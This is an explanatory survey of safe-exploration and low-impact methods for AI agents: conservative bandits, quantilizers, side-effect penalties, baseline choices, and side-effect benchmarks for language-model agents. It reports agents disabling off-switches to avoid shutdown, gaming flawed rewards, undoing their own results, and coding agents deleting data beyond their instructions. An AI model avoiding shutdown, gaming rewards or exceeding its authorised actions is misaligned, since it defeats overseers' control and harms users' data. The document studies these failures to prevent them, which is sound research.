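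with α = 0.1 in the example. The learner can meet this condition by building up a budget. Suppose that the default earns 0.5 per round. Each round of the default puts the learner 0.05 above the required total, while trying an unknown page that might earn nothing could cost 0.45. The learner therefore plays the default nine times and can run its first experiment in round 10. As it learns that some alternatives earn a reasonable amount, experiments use up less of the budget.

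Wu and colleagues' algorithm satisfies the condition with high probability when performance is measured in average rewards, without random noise. Ignoring logarithms, its regret with K alternatives is at most about √(KT) + K/(αb), where b is the default's average reward. The second term is the extra regret from meeting the condition, and it doubles if the company halves α. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm that meets the condition can avoid extra regret of this order in the worst case. Building the whole budget before experimenting multiplies the first term by about 1/(αb), which is 20 in the example.

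Later papers changed what the floor applies to. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the reward the learner actually receives, including noise. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), the expected reward must reach the required fraction in every round. After 900 rounds of the default, the original rule would let a learner use a page that earns nothing for 100 rounds, while the 2026 rule would not allow that page in any round.

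A floor on total reward does not protect against traps. Suppose that a learner presses A on the breakable machine 90 times and then breaks it by pressing B. After 100 rounds its total reward is 90, exactly 90% of what the default would have earned, so it has met the condition throughout. In round 101 it falls below the floor and can never recover. In a bandit problem, the learner can always go back to earning what the default earns, but here it cannot do so once the machine is broken. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that, even without traps, the floor is harder to define once actions change the state of the world, because a policy's reward so far can differ a lot from its long-run average.

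The floor also does not make a bad baseline safe. If the default page misleads customers, showing it still adds to the budget as long as it earns money. The choice of reward matters even with a good baseline. Suppose a taxi company counts a reward of 1 for each trip without an accident, and its current drivers complete 99% of trips safely. A floor of 90% of that reward requires only 89.1% of trips to be safe, which allows almost 11 times as many accidents.

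### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed an agent called a quantilizer that limits the harm from a badly specified goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. This agent would look for the action with the highest expected profit, however strange. A quantilizer instead starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks these actions by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction q.

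The random choice makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's and c(a) ≥ 0 is the action's cost, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. With q = 0.01, a catastrophe that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution can rise to at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This worst case happens when every catastrophic action is in the top 1%. If one of them ranked first, a maximizer would choose it with certainty.

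The bound applies to a single choice. A person who makes 10,000 independent choices from the base distribution has about a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, but a quantilizer could have a 63% chance. The risk can increase even more when a plan has several steps. Suppose a disaster requires two independent steps, each with a base probability of 1 in 1,000, so the base risk is one in a million. A quantilizer that treats each step separately could take each with probability 1 in 10, for a total risk of 1 in 100. Ranking whole plans instead would limit the total risk to 1 in 10,000, but the designer would need a base distribution over whole plans.

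Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when the agent's score leaves out benefits as well as costs. If the missing benefits are unlimited, the guarantee disappears. For example, if half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000, the hidden effects average to zero across the base distribution, but the top 1% of actions by score might all have the hidden cost. Carey proved that when hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

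Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a pinball game, an agent could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better at what the designer wanted than agents trained to maximize the score. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

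If the base distribution is unsafe, the bound quickly becomes useless. With q = 0.01 and a base risk of 1 in 100, it allows a catastrophe with probability 1. The bound can also become useless when the base distribution is a learned imitation of people who are safe. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator might give an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 only because its training data contained no evidence against it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then take that action 1 time in 10, even if no human would ever take it.

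*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a common safeguard in language model training. Developers train the model to earn reward but penalize it for moving too far from a base model, which learned to predict human text. The penalty is large when the new model favours actions that the base model considers very unlikely. However, after a simple event that has never happened before, an agent can switch to a policy that earns almost the maximum reward with only a small total penalty. This is true however safe the humans were, provided that the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator (one that keeps every explanation consistent with its data and favours simple ones). More training data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly.

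They found signs of the same weakness in practice when they trained the language model Mixtral this way. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They propose replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would avoid the problem in theory. The ideal version takes too much computation to run, so they could not test it. Like Kosoy's agent, it would also need a safe person available to answer.

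## Three baselines for penalising an agent's side effects

Some researchers try to limit harm by comparing the state of the world after an agent has acted with a baseline state. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this baseline is a reference point for measuring how much the agent has changed the world, not a level of performance to match. The methods in the previous section instead compare the agent's rewards or choices with those of a mentor, a default action or a trusted distribution.

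A side effect is a change that the agent makes but that its task does not require. Suppose a robot earns reward for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on speed, the robot walks through the vase. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else in the room as well. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a single penalty for any departure from a baseline state:

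total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The agent receives this total at every step. The deviation measure d measures how far the current state is from the baseline state, and the weight β sets how heavily that distance counts. Suppose β × d is 10 for breaking either a vase or an egg. A robot will walk around the vase if the shortcut through it is worth 1 extra point, but a cooking robot will still break the eggs if an omelette is worth 50. The formula distinguishes the two cases only by the size of the task reward, so a robot would also break the vase for a shortcut worth 50.

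### Which state to compare with

Let s₀ be the starting state and sₜ the state after t steps. Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. In simulated worlds, doing nothing is usually one of the agent's available actions.

| Baseline | Baseline state at step t | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The world as it was when the agent started |
| Inaction | I applied t times to s₀ | The world as it would now be had the agent done nothing from the start |
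| Stepwise inaction | I(sₜ₋₁) | The world as it would be had the agent done nothing at the latest step only |

The starting-state and inaction baselines are the same if only the agent changes the world, but they differ once anything else does. After an hour, a clock shows a different time. This is a departure from the starting state but not from the inaction baseline, because the hands would have moved anyway. The stepwise inaction baseline differs from both because it includes everything the agent did before its latest step.

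*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) links each baseline to an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting-state baseline makes sense if people had already arranged things as they wanted. The inaction baseline makes sense if people had already started the right processes, such as a delivery on its way. The stepwise inaction baseline allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

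### How to measure the deviation

Physical change would be a poor choice for d. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, describes an AI system whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. Researchers therefore tend to measure what the agent could still do from each state.

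The simplest measure of this kind is unreachability, or how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = γᴺ

where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. (If chance plays a part, R is the expected value under the best policy.) With γ = 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Unreachability is 1 − R(current; baseline). It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more at no extra cost.

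Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every possible state instead of only the baseline:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

To compute d, the designer compares how reachable each state is from the baseline and from the current state, counts any gain as zero, and averages the losses over all states. Suppose a room has 100 possible states, 40 with an intact vase, and the agent can reach all 100 almost at once from the baseline. Breaking the vase puts those 40 out of reach, so d is 0.40. If the agent could mend the vase in 50 steps, the reachability of each of the 40 would fall only to 0.61, and d would be about 0.16.

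Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method that Turner and colleagues propose, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need not include anything the designer wants. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then earns

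task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ has the same role as β. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 10 and 20 if the agent does nothing and 4, 10 and 22 if it breaks the vase. The changes add up to 8 and the values under inaction to 40, so the deviation is 0.2. With λ = 0.67, the setting Turner and colleagues used, breaking the vase costs 0.13 points. Comparing each action with doing nothing in the same state builds the stepwise inaction baseline into the formula.

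Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that disables its off-switch when it is about to be shut down can achieve more than if it had done nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent may be able to evade the penalty on gains by building a second agent, because the formula covers only what the first one can do.

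Neither measure is entirely free of human values. For example, relative reachability gives every state equal weight, although people care far more about some states than others. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure that ignored human preferences altogether probably could not be useful.

### Interference: a dish on its way to a diner

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. One represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish along by one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. The agent can take two equally short routes there, one of which knocks the dish off the belt.

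Suppose this world has 100 possible states, 60 of them with an uneaten dish, and β is 10. Once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach those 60 states. With the starting state as the baseline, d is 0.6 and the agent loses 6 points per step, even though it never touched the dish. If the agent instead knocks the dish off the belt, it can no longer reach the states in which the dish is further back on the belt. If there are 10 of those, it loses only 1 point per step. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to deprive the person of the meal, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

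With the inaction baseline, the person also eats the dish in the comparison world, so letting it happen is not a deviation and the agent receives no penalty. The stepwise inaction baseline gives the same result, because the dish would have moved along the belt whatever the agent did at the latest step.

The experimental results matched this reasoning. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either of the other two. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, which means it mostly left the dish alone. Adding the starting-state penalty made it take the dish away every time.

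Unreachability was an exception and passed even with the starting-state baseline, but only because of the gridworld's design. The agent can never return the dish to its original place on the belt, so the starting state is out of reach whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always 1 and cannot affect which route the agent chooses.

### Offsetting: a vase rescued from a belt

In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The agent should rescue the vase and then leave it alone.

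With the inaction baseline, the vase breaks in the comparison world because nobody rescues it, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The deviation is small but not zero, even for a measure that counts only losses. The agent would need a few steps to break the rescued vase, so states with a broken vase are slightly less reachable than they are from the baseline.

Suppose the vase would have broken at step 5 without the rescue, and from then on the agent loses 1 point for every step in which the real vase is whole. If the agent leaves the vase alone, it loses 16 points and finishes with 34. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 8, it loses only 3 points and finishes with 47. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, because the agent collects its reward for saving the vase and then cancels the rescue by letting it break.

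The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive by penalising each change only once. Suppose the rescue incurs a 1-point penalty. In the next step, "doing nothing" means leaving the rescued vase where it is, so leaving it there adds no further penalty. Putting the vase back would be a new change with its own penalty, if the penalty also counts delayed effects such as the vase breaking a few steps later.

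| Baseline | Total if the vase stays safe | Total if the agent puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 34 | 47 |
| Stepwise inaction | 49 | 48 at most |

In the experiments, relative reachability with γ = 0.99 and the inaction baseline scored 0. Every deviation measure did well with the stepwise inaction baseline. They also did well with the starting-state baseline, because the vase was whole at the start. The agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the safety penalty had introduced offsetting, as it had interference.

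The inaction baseline worked with one form of relative reachability, which set γ to 1 and counted only losses. An agent that has rescued the vase can still break it, so by that measure it has lost no options and has nothing to offset. But the same measure ignores every change the agent could undo, however long that would take.

The task reward was also part of the problem. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna pointed out that the agent earned its points for removing the vase, not for the vase being whole. In her first version of this world, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again, so she changed the layout so that it could not catch up with a vase it had put back. If the agent in the worked example earned 3 points for every step in which the vase was whole, a penalty of 1 point per step would not give it a reason to break the vase, even with the inaction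 baseline. However, the designer would then have to specify which results of the task should last, and the penalty was meant to save some of that work.

In a gridworld with a box, the choice among the three baselines made no difference. The shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the longer route with every baseline. Unreachability failed with every baseline because both routes leave the agent on the far side of the box, unable to restore the original layout.

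For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 and reported the one that scored best on the designer's true criterion, which the agent could not see. The failures are convincing because those penalties failed at all eight weights. The successes are weaker evidence, because a designer who needs a side-effect penalty usually has no such criterion to tune it with. The agents also used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if they had done nothing.

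### Five tests of attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Completing the task earned 1 point, and a side effect subtracted 2 points, but the agent never saw this penalty. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, and the AUP agents used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals.

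| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

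The starting-state agent interfered with the pallet and the inaction agents put the vase back, as in the sushi and vase experiments. A version of AUP that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test and passed the rest. Turner and colleagues concluded that relative reachability would probably pass all five tests if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and counted gains as well as losses. If so, AUP did better here because it used that baseline and counted gains, not because it uses goals instead of states.

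The two papers' results differ for the starting-state baseline on the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues also ran this test, and none of their agents with that baseline disabled the switch. They suggest this was because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it unless λ was above 1.

Setting λ above 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. Every Qᵢ falls to zero, the fraction in the formula equals 1, and the agent earns 1 − λ, which is −0.5 when λ is 1.5.

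The random goals worked better than one might expect, and five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals also protects its ability to pursue the ones people care about.

Other researchers have since used the stepwise inaction baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction. The paper's penalty covers only changes for the worse.

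### Larger worlds in SafeLife

Computing relative reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, which is a million pairs for a world with only 1,000 states. AUP needs only one estimate per auxiliary goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of test worlds with billions of possible states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the worlds, had said both measures needed more research before anyone could use them at this scale.

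SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score is the distance between the green cells at the end of the episode and those that would have existed if the world had evolved without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife averages over a series of steps after the episode ends, so that moving patterns have time to settle. The agents were trained with a stepwise inaction baseline but scored against an inaction baseline.

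Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used only one auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high, and it was not deliberately connected with green cells. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different states, then usually trained on its real task with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million.

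One comparison agent was trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, and no penalty. The other was penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Agent with a starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
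| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it. The starting state is therefore almost the same as the inaction baseline used in the test, so the agent with the starting-state penalty was trained on something very close to the test measure. In the fourth task, yellow cells keep appearing by themselves, so the agent was penalised for changes it had not made. It moved erratically and rarely earned any reward. Even in the first three tasks it earned less reward than AUP, because it was penalised as much for moving a crate that it could move back as for making a permanent change.

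The 28% figure probably makes AUP look better than it is. In a second set of runs on the same task, with different randomly generated levels, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO while earning 98% of the reward. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that results depended on which levels the agent got. In the main comparison, they tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. Side effects tended to rise as the number of levels grew.

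AUP was also sensitive to its settings. Raising λ above the default made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of what Turner and colleagues had found in gridworlds. The 2020 paper gives no firm explanation for the difference.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents can now delete files, send emails and change databases, so side effects are no longer a problem only for simulated robots. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, observe that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects when testing them. They instead trained small models to distinguish tools that only read data from those that make permanent changes, and to ask the user before using the latter. The models learned to do this for familiar tools, but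 the behaviour carried over only partly to new ones.

Recent tests mostly use a list of permitted changes as their baseline rather than a counterfactual world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to each of 11 language models and counted every change that the user had not authorised. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage might also add a comment to an internal ticket. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The count includes an unauthorised comment that does no harm and that anyone could delete, but excludes any authorised deletion, even a destructive one that relative reachability would penalise heavily.

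When a request was ambiguous, the list of permitted changes was empty, and the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. For these tasks, the standard is almost the same as an inaction baseline. The models broke the standard in 38.8% of runs on these tasks, compared with 8.4% of runs on tasks with a clear request.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran a similar test with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks for a tidy-up and the agent deletes the only copy of some passwords along with the rubbish. Three products that let the agent act freely by default went beyond their instructions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the underlying model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, went beyond its instructions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped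 when the prompt listed what the user had authorised, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed the list.

Other systems check whether an action is reversible before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (2026) searches for later steps that would undo or compensate for a tool call and turns the result into a score. A step that permanently uses something up, or that has an effect outside the system, scores 0. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes of reversibility and cites relative reachability as a forerunner.

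Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments reproduced the problem with the starting-state baseline. An agent edited a file, someone else made further changes, and the system then undid the agent's edit by restoring a saved copy. This returned the file to its exact starting state but erased the other person's work. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

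The closest thing to AUP for language models is a method from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models that act as overseers. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations instead of choosing λ. The system raises λ after a violation and lowers it slightly after each harmless step, so that over time the actual rate settles near the target or below it.

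Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. In one game, over 10 runs of 100 steps, the unconstrained player had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 10.9% and the reward 49.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward 55.5, which is within the margin of error of the unconstrained player's. The method also kept violations close to the target in a coding test where weaker models oversaw a stronger one.

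These games have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the available choice with the fewest violations as the baseline action and counted only violations beyond those it caused. A player that always took the baseline action therefore had a violation rate of 0% by definition, even if every choice at some point in the story would have hurt someone.

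## When doing nothing is a poor baseline

In the gridworld tests, agents with the stepwise inaction baseline neither interfered with other processes nor undid their own good results. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), later described a flaw that those tests had not exposed. She argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the stepwise baseline misses some delayed harm, and that the inaction baseline catches this harm but can reward an agent for undoing what it was supposed to achieve.

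### Harm that arrives later

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it hits the ground, it would have broken whatever the agent did at the latest step, so the simplest stepwise baseline never registers a deviation. Designers therefore compare inaction rollouts from the current state and the baseline state, simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the current state, so the agent incurs the penalty as soon as it lets go.

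Rollouts penalize the agent in advance for predicted harm but give it no reason to prevent that harm afterwards. In Krakovna's example, an agent has to drive along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The agent can brake and accelerate again, or do nothing and hit the pedestrian.

In an example with invented numbers, arriving is worth 20 points, and the agent loses 5 points at each step where the pedestrian's predicted fate differs from the baseline. Running the light takes three steps (accelerate, cross, arrive). In the inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is safe, so an agent that runs the light loses 15 points. An agent that brakes loses only 5, for the one step in which it was heading for the pedestrian.

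With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 5 points for accelerating, whatever it does next. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty. Braking departs from the default, so the agent loses another 5 points if the deviation measure counts changes for the better, as attainable utility preservation (AUP) does.

| Baseline | Total if the agent runs the light | Total if it brakes |
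|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 15 | 10 |
| Inaction | 5 | 15 |

If the measure counts only losses, both totals in the first row are 15, and the agent still has no reason to brake.

The inaction baseline leads to the right behavior here, but it led to the wrong behavior in the conveyor belt example, where the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent offsets an earlier effect of its own actions. Krakovna distinguishes the cases by whether that effect was part of the task's purpose. Saving the vase was the purpose, so the agent should not undo it. Accelerating was only a means of getting somewhere. Opening the front door on the way to the shops is also only a means, and a good agent would close the door behind it. The inaction baseline allows both kinds of offsetting, while the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for either.

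Krakovna proposed returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every step in which the task's result lasts, as in the vase example. If that isn't feasible and rewards are rare, the designer could restart the baseline each time the agent earns a reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline would then be leaving it where it is, so putting it back would count as a deviation.

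Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raised three objections to rewarding an agent for every step in which the task stays done. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of completing the task. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggested instead using a causal graph of the task to decide which effects the agent may offset. It would have to leave alone whatever follows causally from reaching the goal, such as the vase being whole, but could offset anything else. This method requires a causal graph and a distinct goal, and they left tasks that lack either as an open problem.

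In the comments on Krakovna's post, Adam Shimi asked whether an impact measure should also assess how good the baseline is, since the default is sometimes good and sometimes, as with the pedestrian, terrible. Krakovna replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out changes that the agent did not cause, and specifying what should happen would usually take human input for each new environment. She argued that if someone dies in a world where nobody deployed the agent, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This is a good defence of the inaction baseline. It works less well for the stepwise baseline, where the default includes the agent's own earlier actions, because the pedestrian is in danger only because the agent accelerated.

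Shimi also suggested comparing each outcome with the current state. Turner liked the idea but warned that it would encourage an agent to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could stay on, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change. Another commenter, Stuart Armstrong, thought the example showed a need for human concepts, because a pedestrian's death is bad and a pigeon flying away is not. Krakovna answered that the deviation measure should handle that difference, since hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon. But she agreed that impact measures probably can't avoid such concepts entirely.

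### Paying to restrict one's own future choices

A separate objection is that a side-effect penalty can make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to limit what it can choose later. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (Armstrong, 2020) showed that this can happen even when the agent has no wish to do the thing it rules out.

A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button 8 steps away. Its penalty is a form of AUP with one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button. The red button is 7 steps away at the start, 3 at the closest point on the route, and 7 at the end. These distances fit a corridor with a side passage running three squares south from its midpoint to the red button.

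Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, and the red button is worth 1 point and the blue button 2. The robot's ability to reach the red button is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48 at the start and 0.9³ = 0.73 at the midpoint. The walk raises this value by 0.25 and then lowers it by 0.25, and AUP penalises both changes, for a total penalty of 0.50. The blue button is worth 2 × 0.9⁸ = 0.86 after the delay, so the robot ends up with 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36.

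Now suppose the robot can first disable its own southward moves for 12 turns, without using up a turn. The earliest it could reach the red button is then in 15 turns instead of 7. The value of that goal falls from 0.48 to 0.21, and the robot incurs a single penalty of 0.27. The walk adds no further penalty, because at every step the robot would have to wait for its southward moves to return anyway, so it could reach the red button equally soon whether it moved on or stood still. It ends up with 0.59 instead of 0.36.

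The robot never intended to go south. It gains by changing what it could have done, which is what the penalty measures.

The post's title mentions the inaction and starting-state baselines, but its opening and worked example are about the stepwise inaction baseline. A short passage near the end extends the argument to the other two. With either of those, the comparison robot stays at the start, 7 steps from the red button, and the real robot incurs a penalty at every step where it is closer than that. With the numbers above, the penalties total 0.94, more than the blue button is worth. If the robot could arrange to be exactly 7 turns from the red button throughout, it would incur no penalty.

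In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong traced the problem to the deviation measure. AUP measures how well the agent could pursue a goal if it acted optimally, so the result depends on which actions it has. Relative reachability should have the same weakness, because it also depends on where the agent could go. A penalty that only compares two states, such as SafeLife's penalty for each cell that differed from the starting state, does not have this weakness. Armstrong warned that even then an agent might put itself in a state where the "south" button does nothing, which has the same effect as removing the action. One commenter pointed out that the trick fails if someone outside the agent computes the penalty as though the agent still had all its actions.

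### When inaction is dangerous

These arguments assume that doing nothing is at least safe. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it is not safe for a system in continuous control, such as one driving a car on a highway. If the controller stops steering, the car will probably crash. The stepwise inaction baseline never penalises inaction, so it doesn't penalise the crash, but each steering correction counts as a deviation. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over while the car is moving.

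"Doing nothing" can mean either that the agent is in charge of a car but idle, or that nobody installed the agent and a human is driving. Lindner and colleagues note that an earlier definition of the inaction baseline used the second meaning, and that an agent's mere presence can affect the world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also uses the second meaning, with a separate set of probabilities for how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent. In that paper, the expected value of the world without the agent is the threshold below which the agent does harm.

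This threshold doesn't measure how serious the harm is, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. The paper therefore adds a second reference point, the value of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to human preferences, such as a world rearranged at random. If the world without the agent is worth 100 and the rearranged world is worth 0, a broken vase would lower the value to 99.9, while a result of 40 would mean that the agent has undone 60% of what made the world good.

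Another difficulty is that in nonlinear systems such as the weather, small changes can grow until two almost identical starting points lead to very different results. If a difference of one millimetre doubled every minute, it would exceed 1,000 kilometres after half an hour. Any action, even an ordinary movement, can therefore produce a large departure from the inaction baseline. A heavy penalty on such departures makes the agent do nothing, while a light one lets it act but no longer separates a harmful side effect from a harmless change in the weather. A designer who lowers the penalty in steps may go straight from an agent that never moves to one that is unsafe. Agents that predict consequences more accurately have a stronger reason not to move, because they foresee more of the differences.

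Lindner and colleagues discuss comparing probabilities instead of individual histories, an idea they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose an agent's journey changes which days are rainy next month, but the chance of rain on any given day is 30% with or without the journey. If the two histories are otherwise unrelated, one is rainy and the other dry on 42% of days (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A penalty based on probabilities is still zero, because the journey doesn't change them. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had built such a penalty.

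Another proposal is to change the rollouts, which assume that the agent takes one action and then stops. A robot that jumps cannot plan its landing in such a simulation. If the rollout used the agent's actual policy instead, a driver that was going to brake at the red light would incur no penalty for accelerating. The agent could also ask its designer for feedback when it finds a large deviation from the baseline.

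Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts design a baseline policy known to be safe, much as other methods rely on a trusted human's behaviour. They acknowledge that this takes time and isn't always possible. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) proposes a version for insuring AI agents, in which each risky action has a safe default that serves the same purpose but commits the user to less. For example, the default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is recording the proposed deletion. The agent pays a toll equal to the risk of the action minus the risk of its default.

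A contract fixes these defaults in advance so that the operator can't choose one that makes the toll look small. Suppose paying an invoice carries a risk of 50, and the default, drafting the payment, carries a risk of 5. The toll is then 45. If the operator could name a different payment method with a risk of 48 as the default, the toll would be only 2. The scheme still depends on someone knowing a safe default beforehand, which is hard on a highway.

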